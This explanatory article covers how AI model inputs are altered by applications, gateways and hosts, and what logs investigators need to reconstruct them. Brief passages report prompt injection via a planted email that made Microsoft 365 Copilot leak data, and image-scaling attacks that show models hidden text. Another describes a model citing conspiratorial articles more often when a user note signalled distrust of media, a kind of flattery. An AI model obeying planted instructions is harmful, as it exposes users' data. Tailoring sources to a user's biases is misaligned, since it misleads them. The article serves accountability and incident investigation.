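# Logging and Disclosing Exactly What an AI System Was Shown

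## How a request changes before the model receives it

A large language model takes in text, often with images or sound, and produces a response. Most people use one through an application, such as a chat website or a coding assistant, which rarely sends the model only what they typed. The application adds instructions, earlier messages, documents and search results, and cuts some of this material when the total grows too long. The model host, the company whose servers run the model, may then change the request again. An investigator looking into a harmful answer, a user who disputes one and a court that has to judge it will all want to know what the model was shown, and the conversation on the screen is only a partial record of that.

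User input is what a person typed, spoke or uploaded, before any software changed it. Assembled input is the full request that the application builds and sends to the host. Received input is what the model computed on, after the host's additions, cuts and conversions. A model call is one request and its response. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many model calls, using tools such as a browser or a command line. It may make hundreds of calls in answer to one typed sentence, and each call has its own assembled input and received input.

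### What the application adds

*Explore the context window*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an illustrative session with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A programmer asks the agent to fix a login bug. The request is 45 tokens long. A token is the unit, often a word or part of a word, into which software splits text before a model processes it. About 7,850 tokens are already in place when the request arrives, and the programmer's terminal displays none of them.

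More than half of those, 4,200 tokens, are the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines it as an input that the developer includes by default whenever someone uses the agent through the developer's own interface. The paper also notes that a request sent straight to the model's programming interface may have no system prompt at all. A tester who sends a user's sentence to the same model that way may therefore be testing something quite different. The instructions can greatly affect what the model writes. In May 2025, a changed system prompt led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up an alleged genocide in unrelated conversations.

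Scaffolding is the software that builds the model's inputs, runs its tools and passes on its outputs. According to Ezell and colleagues, it often contains a template that combines the system prompt, the user's words and material from tools. It can also leave things out by mistake. They give the example of a software agent that fails to fix a bug because it never receives all the error messages in the terminal. Someone who read only the agent's answer would probably attribute the failure to poor reasoning.

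The next addition is stored memory, which in the Claude Code session is a file of notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions. It contributes 680 tokens. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or the first 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. If the file is longer, the model does not receive the rest, and an investigator who later copies the whole file would overstate what the model was shown in that call. The remaining 2,970 tokens are the programmer's general preferences, the project's conventions, details of the computer, and lists of available tools and skills (a skill is a set of instructions that the model can load when it needs them). The programmer or a colleague wrote some of this, perhaps months earlier, and may well have forgotten it.

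Many applications also search a collection of documents, retrieve the passages that best match the request and add them to the model's input. The model then receives a few paragraphs, though the user may assume it has the whole report. If the search finds a rule but misses the exception on the next page, the model answers from the rule alone. Retrieval also brings in text written by people outside the conversation. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which security testers planted instructions in an email and got Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge. The planted instructions became part of the model's input even though the user had typed nothing harmful.

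Tool definitions tell the model what it can call and with what arguments, and tool results come back as further input. By default, Claude Code lists some of its tools by name only and loads a full definition when a task calls for it, so the definitions in the model's input change during a session. Results are much longer than definitions. When the agent reads a source file of 2,400 tokens, the terminal displays only a line with the file's name. A test run returns 1,200 tokens, but the programmer sees only the number of tests passed. A small formatting program that runs after each edit adds another 120 tokens without any notice on the screen. The program's ordinary printed output goes to a debug log and never enters the model's input, so a log can include text the model never received as well as omit text it did receive.

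Requests are harder to trace when one model delegates work to another. Later in the same session, the programmer asks for research on session timeouts, and the main model starts a second model, called a subagent, to do it. The subagent gets a shorter system prompt, its own copy of the project conventions and a 120-token task description written by the main model. It does not get the conversation so far. It reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token summary. The main model therefore bases its answer on a summary of files it has never received, and no single call contains both the programmer's original words and the contents of those files.

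Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* describes a larger system built on this principle. At Slack, a workplace-messaging company, teams of agents investigate security alerts over hundreds of calls. Slack passes no message history from one agent run to the next. Each agent receives some mix of a running journal, a scored review of findings and a timeline, all written by other agents. This keeps the agents focused, but one model's mistake can become another's input. Of 170,000 findings, Slack's reviewing agent rated slightly more than a quarter below plausible. Slack built the review to catch such findings, but the reviewing agent is also a language model and can make mistakes itself.

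### What drops out of a long conversation

Language model interfaces generally keep nothing between calls, so the caller has to resend the complete message history with each request, as Slack explains. One exception is OpenAI, which lets an application send only the newest message and an identifier for the previous response. OpenAI's servers then supply the earlier messages. A copy of that request would contain only the newest message and the identifier.

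The conversation history has to fit the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, this is 1 million tokens for its current models and 200,000 for most older ones. The system prompt, tool definitions, tool results, images, documents and the response all count toward it. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's programming interface returns an error, so the developer finds out at once. Chat applications can instead drop the oldest messages to make room for new ones, so a user may still see messages on the screen that the model no longer receives.

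Applications start cutting the input well before it reaches the limit, partly to save money and partly because, as Anthropic notes, models recall material less accurately as the input grows. The usual method is compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* distinguishes cases by who decides when this happens: the application may ask for a summary, the host may write one once the input passes a size the developer has set, or the developer may run a separate summariser. The developer can also change what the summary keeps by replacing the standard instructions for writing it. When Claude Code compacts a session, the user sees a notice that it has done so, but the terminal does not display the summarising.

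Compaction affects each kind of material differently, which matters when working out whether an instruction was still in force. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, the system prompt stays unchanged. The main file of project conventions is reloaded from disk, so the model presumably receives any edits made since the session began. Rules that apply only to certain files are dropped until the model next reads a matching file. Skills that the model has used are restored, but only up to 5,000 tokens each and 25,000 in total, with the end of the text cut off. A safety rule at the end of a long skill could therefore be present before compaction and missing afterwards. The conversation itself loses full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning, and in Anthropic's illustration it shrinks to 12% of its former length.

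When OpenAI's servers compact a conversation, they return an encrypted item that, unlike a plain-text summary, can't be read in a log. OpenAI describes it as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The application sends this item back with its next request, so a developer can store every byte the application sent and still be unable to read part of it. The item can also contain definitions of tools that the developer added mid-conversation. A contributor to the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID* quoted an earlier version of OpenAI's documentation, under which users' messages were kept word for word while the model's replies, its tool calls and their results went into the encrypted item. The manual for the testing software made by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise describes compaction by the host as turning the conversation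 into a "provider-specific representation".

### What the host changes

The developer could in principle copy everything described so far when sending the request, whether or not it is readable. The host makes its changes after the request is sent, so that copy would not include them.

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes the clearest example, a feature that lets developers have Anthropic's servers clear old tool results from long conversations before the input reaches the model. By default, clearing begins once the input passes 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool uses. The servers replace each cleared result with a short placeholder, while the application keeps the full history. Suppose an agent reads a contract early in a task and misquotes it after the servers have cleared it. The application's log would show the contract in the later request, although the model received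 only the placeholder. The response reports how many tool uses and tokens the servers cleared, so a developer who keeps responses as well as requests can detect the change.

Other changes happen without the developer turning on a setting. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and applications may send that reasoning back in later requests. For older Claude models, Anthropic's servers remove the reasoning from earlier turns, while for newer ones they keep it by default. For two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the servers insert a line giving the total size of the context window, then an updated count of the remaining space after each tool call. Anthropic documents both practices. Because they depend on the model, different models can receive different inputs from the same request.

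A request may also pass through another company or program between the application and the host. LiteLLM, for example, is gateway software that relays requests from one application to many hosts. According to LiteLLM's *Claude Code* documentation, when a host lacks the relevant feature, the gateway can clear tool results itself, or have another model write a summary and insert it ahead of the conversation. In that case, the application's copy of the request and the host's rules are not enough to work out what the model received.

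A chat template then joins the parts into one sequence, with markers between them, such as one that closes the system prompt and one that opens the user's turn. The model relies heavily on these markers to distinguish a developer's instruction from a line in a pasted document, and a faulty template can change the model's behaviour without altering a word anyone wrote. People who run a downloadable model on their own machines can usually read its template, but with a hosted model, the host applies the template. Anthropic's *Define tools* explains that when a request includes tools, the servers build a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own system prompt. In a version that Anthropic published in 2025, the developer's text came after an opening sentence about tools, formatting instructions and the list of definitions.

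Last, software splits the sequence into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. For plain text this step loses little, since the numbers can normally be converted back into the same characters, but models with different vocabularies turn the same text into different sequences. The developer typically gets back a count of the tokens. Anthropic offers a service that counts tokens before a request is sent, and its *Token counting* describes these counts as estimates that may include tokens Anthropic has added automatically. A large gap between the count and the log is a good reason to look for missing material, but a small gap does not prove that the log is complete.

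### Files, images and speech

Either the application or the host converts files before the model receives them, and this conversion can lose far more information than the handling of typed text does.

A PDF can reach a model as text or as pictures. Text extraction software reads the characters stored in the file, and it may run two columns together, scramble a table or skip a chart. A scanned contract often contains no stored characters, so extraction returns nothing unless the software can also recognise letters in an image. Extraction can also pick up text that a human reader cannot see, such as white words on a white page. When the pages become pictures, their size matters, and Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* notes that Anthropic's servers set the dimensions, which the sender does not control.

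If software reduces a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, about what a phone produces, to 1,500 by 1,125, the copy has about 1.69 million pixels, or 14% of the original's 12 million. Each side is 37.5% of its former length, so lettering 12 pixels high becomes 4.5 pixels high. A person looking at the original can read that print, but the copy has too few pixels to form most letters, and the model may find the print illegible or guess at it.

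Actual limits on image size vary by model and setting. Anthropic's *Vision* gives a maximum of 2,576 pixels on the long edge for models from Claude 4.7 onward and 1,568 for the others. A second limit, on the number of 28-by-28-pixel patches into which the servers divide the image, determines the final size of most photographs. OpenAI lets developers choose a level of detail for GPT-6 Astra. The "low" setting fits the image into a 512-pixel square, while the default leaves a photograph of this size unchanged. The table applies these rules to the same photograph.

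| Handling | Size after resizing | Pixels kept | Height of 12-pixel lettering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1,500 × 1,125 | 14% | 4.5 pixels |
| Anthropic, older models | 1,269 × 952 | 10% | 3.8 pixels |
| Anthropic, Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 31% | 6.6 pixels |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512 × 384 | 1.6% | 1.5 pixels |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, default | 4,000 × 3,000 | 100% | 12 pixels |

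The original file alone therefore cannot establish whether the model received a legible warning label, because that also depends on the model and the setting. Developers can have Anthropic's servers reject oversized images instead of shrinking them, but this option does not cover PDF pages. Resizing can also reveal hidden text. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, reports that a resized image can show a model text that people did not see at full size.

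Images can lose more than resolution before the model receives them. Anthropic does not pass image metadata to the model, so the model does not receive the time and place stored in a photograph unless someone types them in. It receives only the first frame of an animation. An application can also send a web address instead of the image and let the host fetch it. The assembled input then contains only the address, and whoever controls that address can later replace the picture.

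If a model cannot take in sound directly, a separate program first turns recorded speech into text. A misheard name or a dropped "not" then reaches the model as though the speaker had said it that way, and tone and hesitation are lost. Unless somebody keeps the recording, nobody can later tell the program's errors from the speaker's.

### Why a chat transcript is only part of the assembled input

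When a dispute begins, most people have only a transcript, which can omit much of the assembled input. Anthropic marks each item in the Claude Code session according to whether the terminal displays it in full, replaces it with a one-line notice or leaves it out. The items that entered the main model's context before compaction total about 22,200 tokens. The terminal displayed about 3,700 of them in full, roughly one in six, replaced about 10,500 with one-line notices and left out the other 8,100 or so. These numbers are illustrative, and a coding agent reads far more files than a simple chatbot does. The share displayed will often be higher elsewhere, though even a simple chatbot usually has a system prompt.

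OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets conventions for recording what software does, has separate fields for different kinds of missing material. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes one for the chat history, one for system instructions supplied outside that history, and one for tool definitions. A developer has to switch each of them on. The chat-history field can hold more than a user's transcript because it includes the tool results that the screen abbreviates.

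A transcript can also contain too much. It keeps messages that the application has since dropped or summarised, and it presents them as one conversation, although the application assembled a new input for every call. Someone who pastes the whole transcript back into the model may be sending a request that the application never made.

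## What an input record has to contain

An input record is stored data from which someone can reconstruct what a model received in one call. A record is adequate if a competent person who was not there and has no access to the running application can use it to rebuild that input. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly says that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions. It calls for developers to log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including rejected plans. An input record is narrower because it covers only what went into the model, not why the model responded as it did.

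An input record is also narrower than a log. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) uses "log" for any record that comes from using an AI system, including terminal commands and error codes. A company can keep enormous logs and still lack a complete input record, for example if it stored every question and answer but none of the documents that its search software added to the input.

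The rebuilt text should match the original exactly. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of two language models, reports that a missing newline or a trailing space in the deployed template can make a trained model perform significantly worse. With a hosted model, a developer can match the assembled input exactly but usually has to infer the host's changes from its documentation and its responses. Asking the model afterwards what it received, or why it answered as it did, cannot replace a record of the input. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes replay, which means checking a decision again against the recorded inputs, from asking a model to "invent a retrospective rationale".

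### Which information bears on which cause

Ezell and colleagues consider three kinds of possible cause for an incident and identify the information that would reveal each. System factors, which include training data, the system prompt and the scaffolding, come from an agent's development and stay the same between uses. Contextual factors are specific to a particular use and include the task, the tools and the available information. For example, a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders may give generic advice when a limit on requests blocks the lookup. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled its input, such as overlooking a relevant fact. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that agents think as people do.

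The framework then lists the information an investigator needs under three headings: activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. In the paper's table, users' prompts, outside information such as web pages, and all tool information, from version numbers to error messages, are relevant to contextual factors. Scaffolding logs, change logs and system artifacts such as code are relevant to system factors. Reasoning traces, responses, actions and metadata are relevant to all three kinds of cause. So are the configuration (model version, random seed and similar settings) and access to the model itself, but Ezell and colleagues mark these two as useful mainly for reconstruction.

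The table seems too strict in not connecting users' prompts or outside information with cognitive errors. Before concluding that an agent overlooked a warning, an investigator must establish that the warning was in its input. Otherwise the investigator cannot distinguish an error of attention from a missing document.

Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete inputs and outputs by default, both for the model and for other components, such as filters and the code that interprets responses. Each entry should include a timestamp, location data, anonymised user and session identifiers, and an identifier for the component that produced it. They distinguish these logs from an incident report, which can contain a redacted version. They recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an investigation needs more time or where incidents are more likely or more serious,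 for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. Under zero data retention, where the host does not store prompts and outputs after processing, a full investigation may be impossible. They suggest strict eligibility rules for this option.

Some designs deliberately store less. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes recording the action a model proposed, the safety rules that software applied to it, any human approval, what actually ran and what changed. It leaves out the model's reasoning because reasoning varies between models, raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and may fall under a contractual ban on logging. This design is reasonable for establishing what an agent did, but when an application sends earlier reasoning back to the model, an input record without that reasoning is incomplete.

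### Records of versions and approvals

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a different kind of record, which covers a system's whole life in chronological order: the choice of model, its training data, tests, deployments, configuration changes and incidents. The record also includes people's decisions. If a manager approves a release or waives a control, the entry gives the manager's identity, the reason and any conditions.

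Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the proposal with BankGPT, an imagined assistant that answers mortgage questions. A customer follows its advice, then learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage does not suit their income and risk profile. The bank can use the trail to find out which model version, prompt template and settings were active, which customers had access and who had approved the release. Without the trail, it would have to piece this together from configuration files and emails. But they acknowledge that the bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview staff to learn why this customer got bad advice. The trail records the state of the system that day, but the cause may be specific to the conversation, such as a misread income figure.

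They also recommend keeping as little raw text as possible, unlike Ezell and colleagues. Their demonstration software stores a hash of each request and response, with an optional short preview. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. The bank could use it to confirm that a copy of the conversation is genuine, but nobody could recover the conversation from the hash alone. The proposal lets entries point to fuller logs under stricter access controls, so the two approaches can work together. If an input record holds the text and the same deployment identifier as the life-cycle trail, an investigator can trace a faulty instruction to the person who approved it.

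### The fields

Research on data provenance gives little guidance on which fields to keep, because it mostly traces training data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) treats the processing of prompts before they reach the model as a grey zone. People who build and test agents offer better examples. The software in *AgentRewind* (2026) writes one record for each model call, containing the messages, model settings, tool definitions, response, token counts and a hash of the input.

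*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes software called TRACE that keeps a fuller record. TRACE saves the complete context before each call and the request as sent to the host. It also records when the software selected each stored memory, how it turned the memory into text and where it inserted that text. In an experiment with TRACE, six models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, each with the same ten search results. The inputs differed only in whether they included a short note about the user. A note that the user liked a particular publisher raised the chance of that publisher appearing among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note about a houseplant had no detectable effect. When the note described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an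 article with a false or conspiratorial claim in 54% of answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited one. An auditor who had only the questions and search results could not have explained these differences.

A record should keep every message in order, with its role (system, user, assistant or tool) and its origin. The origin matters because Hagar delivered the note as a hidden message in the user's role, and an investigator who saw only the role would assume that the person had typed it. The record should also include the system prompt's full text, which establishes what the instructions were, and its version number, which helps to find other calls that used the same prompt.

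For each retrieved passage, the record needs the text, its position and the version of the source document. Search software often confuses versions. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives an example in which a standard search on a question about version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a programming tool, also returned passages about versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when someone amends a policy from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions match a customer's question almost equally well. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, rightly propose recording what entered the context window instead of everything the agent could have searched. But their sample record lists passages by identifier and gives only their total length. If an editor later changes a passage and keeps its identifier, the record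 will lead to the wrong text.

For tools, the record needs the definitions as the application sent them, the arguments of each call, and the results. For files, it needs the original, the converted copy, and the converter's version and settings.

The exact model version can be hard to establish because gateway software may switch to another model when the one the application requested is unavailable. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026) therefore has separate fields for the requested model, the model that answered and any substitutes tried. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also has separate fields for the requested model and the one that answered, but it makes both optional, while requiring the version of the scaffolding. An input record should include all of these details whenever they are available.

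Sampling settings control how software chooses each token from the model's likely continuations. They are not part of the text the model receives, but anyone who replays the call will need them, including any left at their defaults. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (Ning, 2026) reports that the experimental software left two sampling settings unset and that nobody recorded the host's default values. A later researcher could send the same request and unknowingly use different settings.

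The record also needs an entry each time software shortens or summarises the conversation, showing the affected messages and their replacement text. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends distinguishing evidence withheld under a policy from evidence the system never captured. Otherwise, a blank field could mean that the message was empty, that someone redacted it or that the logging software failed. The paper also advises giving the record format its own version number so that later readers can interpret old entries.

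Finally, each record needs a timestamp and identifiers for the call, the call that led to it, the conversation and the user (under a pseudonym). According to *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), isolated records of model and tool calls are not enough to follow an agent's work unless something ties them to the same run. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) adds that even a complete, ordered set of calls does not show how they depend on one another. These links take deliberate work. The systems examined for *Tracing the Messy Middle* had no default equivalent of task identifiers or of session identifiers shared across tools.

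### Storing the final input or its parts

A developer can store the final input, which is the whole request as the application sent it or, for a self-run model, the full sequence of tokens. Alternatively, the developer can store the input's parts (messages, prompt version, document identifiers and so on) with the code that joins them, and run that code again when someone needs the input. Storing parts preserves the source of each one and saves space, since a system prompt used in a million calls needs only one copy. But this approach works only if everything the code depends on stays available and unchanged.

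The template is one such dependency. Meta's prompt format for Llama 3.1, a downloadable model, includes a line with today's date in the system message. chrisjcundy complained in *Way to disable date-dependent formatting in `chat_template`?* that the usual function for applying the template fills in the current date. Rebuilding a September call in December therefore produces an input with a December date, which could change the answer to any question about a deadline. The software library *hf chat template* can use the machine's local clock and time zone, so two computers may fill in different dates around midnight. It can also use a clock fixed at a chosen time, which solves the problem if the record includes that time.

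Templates also differ in ways that a developer may not expect. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a setting that controls whether a marker is added at the end to open the model's turn, so the same chat can produce different text. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) found that four sizes of one model family came with two versions of this ending, one 10 tokens long and the other 14. For Dream-7B, the software described in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) inserts a default system message that the user did not write. The record therefore needs the exact template file, its settings and the model it belongs to.

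A changed search index can cause larger differences. Ning kept the requested model, prompt and search method fixed and expanded a collection of web documents from one section to seven. For each of 400 questions, the software retrieved the eight best matches from each collection. On average, the two sets of results shared only 1.19 documents, and no question kept the same set. Most answers kept their meaning, but for 40 questions, both runs with the small collection agreed on one answer and both runs with the large collection agreed on a different one. When the collection stayed the same, repeated searches returned identical documents and text, so rebuilding an input from its parts can work while the index is frozen. A sevenfold expansion is much bigger than most updates, but replacing even a single document can change a customer's answer if the answer depended on that document.

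Descriptions of the code are not reliable either. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports an audit of its own experiment, which found that two of its test systems had run a different component from the one described. It concludes that records of actual runs are better evidence than descriptions or configuration files. *Diviner* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in large computer systems. Its engineers replay old cases with the original alert, the saved tool responses, and the versions of the model, configuration and knowledge base available at the time. They use these replays to compare versions of their system and do not expect to recreate an incident exactly.

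The safest record contains the final input with its parts labeled. If that takes too much space, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a useful check. After each response during training, software rebuilds the conversation from its stored pieces and confirms that the result exactly matches the stored text. An application could do the same when it makes a call, then keep only the parts and a hash of the final input. This would catch a faulty template immediately. It would not help if someone later deleted a document from the index, so the record still needs to include the passages themselves.

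### One call by a bank's chatbot

In an invented example, a customer uploads a card statement on 14 October 2026 and asks a bank's support chatbot whether they can still dispute a gym payment made on 2 September. The chatbot replies that the 30-day deadline has passed. But the bank had extended the deadline to 60 days on 1 September, so the customer had until 1 November. The customer had also said at the start of the chat that they reported the payment at a branch on 10 September.

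The table shows the record of the call that produced the answer. In an earlier call, the model requested a lookup of the customer's card, and the result of that lookup is part of this input. The last column gives a question that nobody could reliably answer if the bank had not kept that row's information anywhere.

| Field | What the bank stored | Question left open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered messages | Messages 3 to 7, with roles and origins | What exactly had the customer asked? |
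| System prompt | Version 31 and its full text, including the date | Had the bank instructed the model to refer deadline questions to staff? |
| Retrieved passages | The 30-day rule, from version 7 of the disputes policy | Did the model receive the old rule or misread the new one? |
| Tool definitions | Card lookup; opening a dispute | Could the model have opened a dispute itself? |
| Tool results | Card active, no open dispute | Did the lookup find the branch report? |
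| Original file | The two-page PDF statement | Was the payment date correct on the statement? |
| Converted file | Extracted text with the date 2 September | Which payment date did the model receive? |
| Converter version | Version 4.1 and its settings | Could the same converter have misread other statements? |
| Model version | The model requested and the dated version the host reported | Had the model changed since the bank tested it? |
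| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, limit of 400 tokens | Would the model usually give this answer to the same input? |
| Truncation events | Application removed messages 1 and 2 | Did the model overlook the branch visit or never receive it? |
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:42:07 UTC | Which policy was in force at the time? |
| Identifiers | Call, previous call, conversation, customer pseudonym and deployment | Does this record belong to the customer's complaint? |
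| Final input | Full request as sent, and its hash | Did the application join the parts correctly? |
| Response | The answer, token count and any changes the host reported | Is there any sign that the host added or removed material? |

With the complete record, an investigator can see that the model correctly applied the rule it received, since 42 days had passed and the passage allowed 30. Retraining the model would not fix either of the actual faults, which were that the bank had left an outdated policy in its search index and that its application had removed the message about the branch visit. In the terms used by Ezell and colleagues, the outdated passage is a contextual factor, and the removal is a system factor because it is a fault in the scaffolding.

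Without the retrieved passages in the record, the bank might compare the answer with its current policy and conclude that the model had made up the 30-day rule. If the record had the passage but no document version, the investigator would find the wrong deadline but not know whether it came from an old policy or an error in the current one. Without a truncation entry, the customer's screenshot would seem to show that the model had ignored the branch visit.

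The final input can partly replace some of the other fields. It contains the messages, system prompt, passages, tool definitions, tool results and converted text, so an investigator could recover their wording without the separate copies. Because it is a copy of the whole request, it also contains the sampling settings that the application chose and the name of the model it requested. It does not contain the original file, the removed messages, any settings left at the host's defaults or the model version that the host reported, and it may not include document versions. A bank that could keep only one of these fields should probably keep the final input.

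## Where to capture the input, and what logging tools keep by default

The bank in the example could keep its final input because its own application built and sent the request. Software on the customer's device, a gateway between the bank and the model host, or the host itself could also have recorded the request. Each handles it at a different stage, so their copies would differ.

### Four capture points

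The user's device has the words as typed, the photograph at full size, and the recording before any software turned it into text. If the application is a website, the device has little else, because the site's servers add the system prompt and the retrieved documents after the message leaves the browser. With a coding agent, much of the application runs on the user's computer. *Claude Code Context Management Research*, a set of personal notes by lin-guanguo, describes a session file that Claude Code writes to the local disk, with one message or event per line. Anthropic's servers can drop everything before a summary, so this file may contain messages that the model no longer receives. The user can also edit or delete the file, which weakens it as evidence.

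The application has the most useful information, because it can record which document a passage came from, which version of the system prompt it used and which messages it dropped. Later stages don't have this information unless the application passes it on. But the application can easily record the request too early, before a library changes it. Anthropic's programming library, for example, has an optional component that resends a refused request to another model. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, this component also removes the blocks it added to the conversation history when it sends later requests. If the application logs the request when it calls the library, the log shows one request even if the library sent two. The application should therefore copy the finished request just before it goes out over the network, and also keep the labelled parts from earlier.

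A gateway receives finished requests from many applications, so a company can apply one logging policy to all of them, including those whose developers never set up logging. The gateway's log usually doesn't show where the text came from, since a retrieved passage arrives as part of a message, and it omits requests from any application that connects to the host directly. Gateways also change requests, so the operator needs to log each one both as it arrives and as it leaves. LiteLLM documents a case in which an application asks for compaction and the gateway forwards the request to OpenAI, but the gateway's response doesn't show that OpenAI compacted anything. The application sends the full history again with the next request, and OpenAI compacts it again. The application's log would show the whole conversation every time, although the model worked from a compacted version.

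Someone who had only the application's request could also make the opposite error and conclude that the model had received a summary when it hadn't. Where LiteLLM has to arrange the summary itself, it does so only if someone has chosen a model for the job in the gateway's settings. Otherwise it leaves the conversation unchanged and returns an error code, even though the request asked for compaction.

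Only the host, which runs the model, has the input exactly as the model received it, because the host applies the chat template, adds its own instructions and resizes the images. It generally does not have the user's original file or know that a passage came from an outdated policy. Depending on its retention period, it may also have deleted its copy of the input by the time someone asks for it. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own machines is its own host and can store the exact sequence of tokens. Everyone else should probably make the main record in the application and add whatever the host reports about its changes to the input.

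### What hosts report back

An application can't read a host's safety instructions or formatting, but it can often detect that the host changed something. For example, several current Claude models have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and a developer can have Anthropic's servers retry a declined request on another model. Anthropic then names the model that answered, marks where in the response one model took over from another, and lists every attempt with its token counts.

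A log needs the model name and the list of attempts from each response, as well as the marker. For about an hour after a switch, the servers send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute. Those responses have no marker because no model declined anything on that turn, so a log that relied on markers alone would attribute them to the wrong model. Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, records which model produced each response, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

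Switching models can also change the input. If the first model declines partway through a streamed answer, the second model receives the text so far and continues from it. If the answer isn't streamed, the second model starts again without that text.

The exact model version is less certain. *Crear un mensaje*, the Spanish edition of a page in Anthropic's programming reference, lists Claude Haiku 4.5 under both a plain name and one ending in the date 20251001. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have only a plain name, which would not reveal a later change to the model behind it. The same page describes a diagnostic that could help. Hosts save their processing of a prompt's opening to reuse when the next request begins the same way. If an application sends the identifier of an earlier response, Anthropic's servers compare fingerprints of the two prompts and give a reason when they could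 not reuse that work, such as a change of model. Anthropic presumably built this to help developers cut costs, but it also gives them a rare way to check the start of a prompt against the host's own copy.

For some changes, the host returns the content itself. Web searches, page fetches and code execution can run on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that the developer sees the results directly. The results arrive in the response, so a log of requests alone would miss them until the application sent them back on a later turn. The response also gives the number of searches and fetches, which a developer can compare with the logged results. When Anthropic's servers compact a conversation, they return the summary in a separate block, according to Anthropic's *Compaction*. OpenAI returns an encrypted item instead, so the developer can see that compaction happened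 but can't read the summary.

For other changes to the input, the developer gets only a number. When a request includes tools, Anthropic adds 286 tokens of instructions for Claude Opus 5.5, and its tool documentation gives their length but not their wording. For Claude Haiku 5.5, it adds 286 tokens, or 406 if the request requires the model to use a tool. When Anthropic clears tool results, it reports how many. It removes the oldest first, so a developer with that number, the full history and the settings can work out which results the model did not see.

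Some entries in a request are also abbreviations. A developer can declare a whole family of browser tools in one line, which Anthropic's servers replace with a full definition, or ask for the "latest" version of a skill. In both cases, the log would contain the short form, and the investigator would have to find out what it stood for when the request was made.

An older OpenAI setting causes a worse problem. If a developer sets truncation to "auto", OpenAI drops items from the beginning of a conversation that is too long for the context window, and on some models it starts before the window is full. OpenAI has deprecated this setting, and by default an overlong request now fails. Teams that still use the setting may have logs that include messages the model never received.

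### OpenTelemetry's defaults

Many developers will use monitoring software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions instead of writing their own logging code. The basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation (such as a model call) with named fields. Because the conventions fix the field names, one company's monitoring product can read data from another company's software.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI still have the status "Development", and its notice *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release as of August 21. Datadog's monthly summary, *OpenTelemetry News*, mentions none through October. Software that already used the conventions should keep producing the old format, version 1.36.0 or earlier, until a developer switches it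 over. Two applications that both use OpenTelemetry may therefore log different fields, so anyone comparing their logs should check the versions first.

The version of the conventions from before the move recommends recording the model that answered, the token counts and the main sampling settings. Messages, system instructions, tool definitions, tool arguments and tool results are opt-in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also makes an agent's system instructions opt-in. A company that installs standard monitoring and keeps the default settings may therefore have logs that show when each call took place and how long its input was, but don't include the input itself.

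OpenTelemetry gives several reasons for this default. Instructions and messages are sensitive and often large, and storing them costs money and may conflict with privacy law. People who need to know why a service is slow should not necessarily be able to read customers' messages, so performance data and messages may need different access rules. For tool definitions, the only stated reason is size. These are good reasons for software whose main job is to find slow or failing services, but the default omits the content needed to reconstruct an input.

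Developers can choose between three usage patterns:

1. Record no instructions, inputs or outputs. This is the default.
2. Record them in the span's own fields. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable when the volume is manageable and either privacy rules do not apply or the storage complies with them, for example in testing before release.
3. Store them elsewhere and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems with a lot of data or sensitive content.

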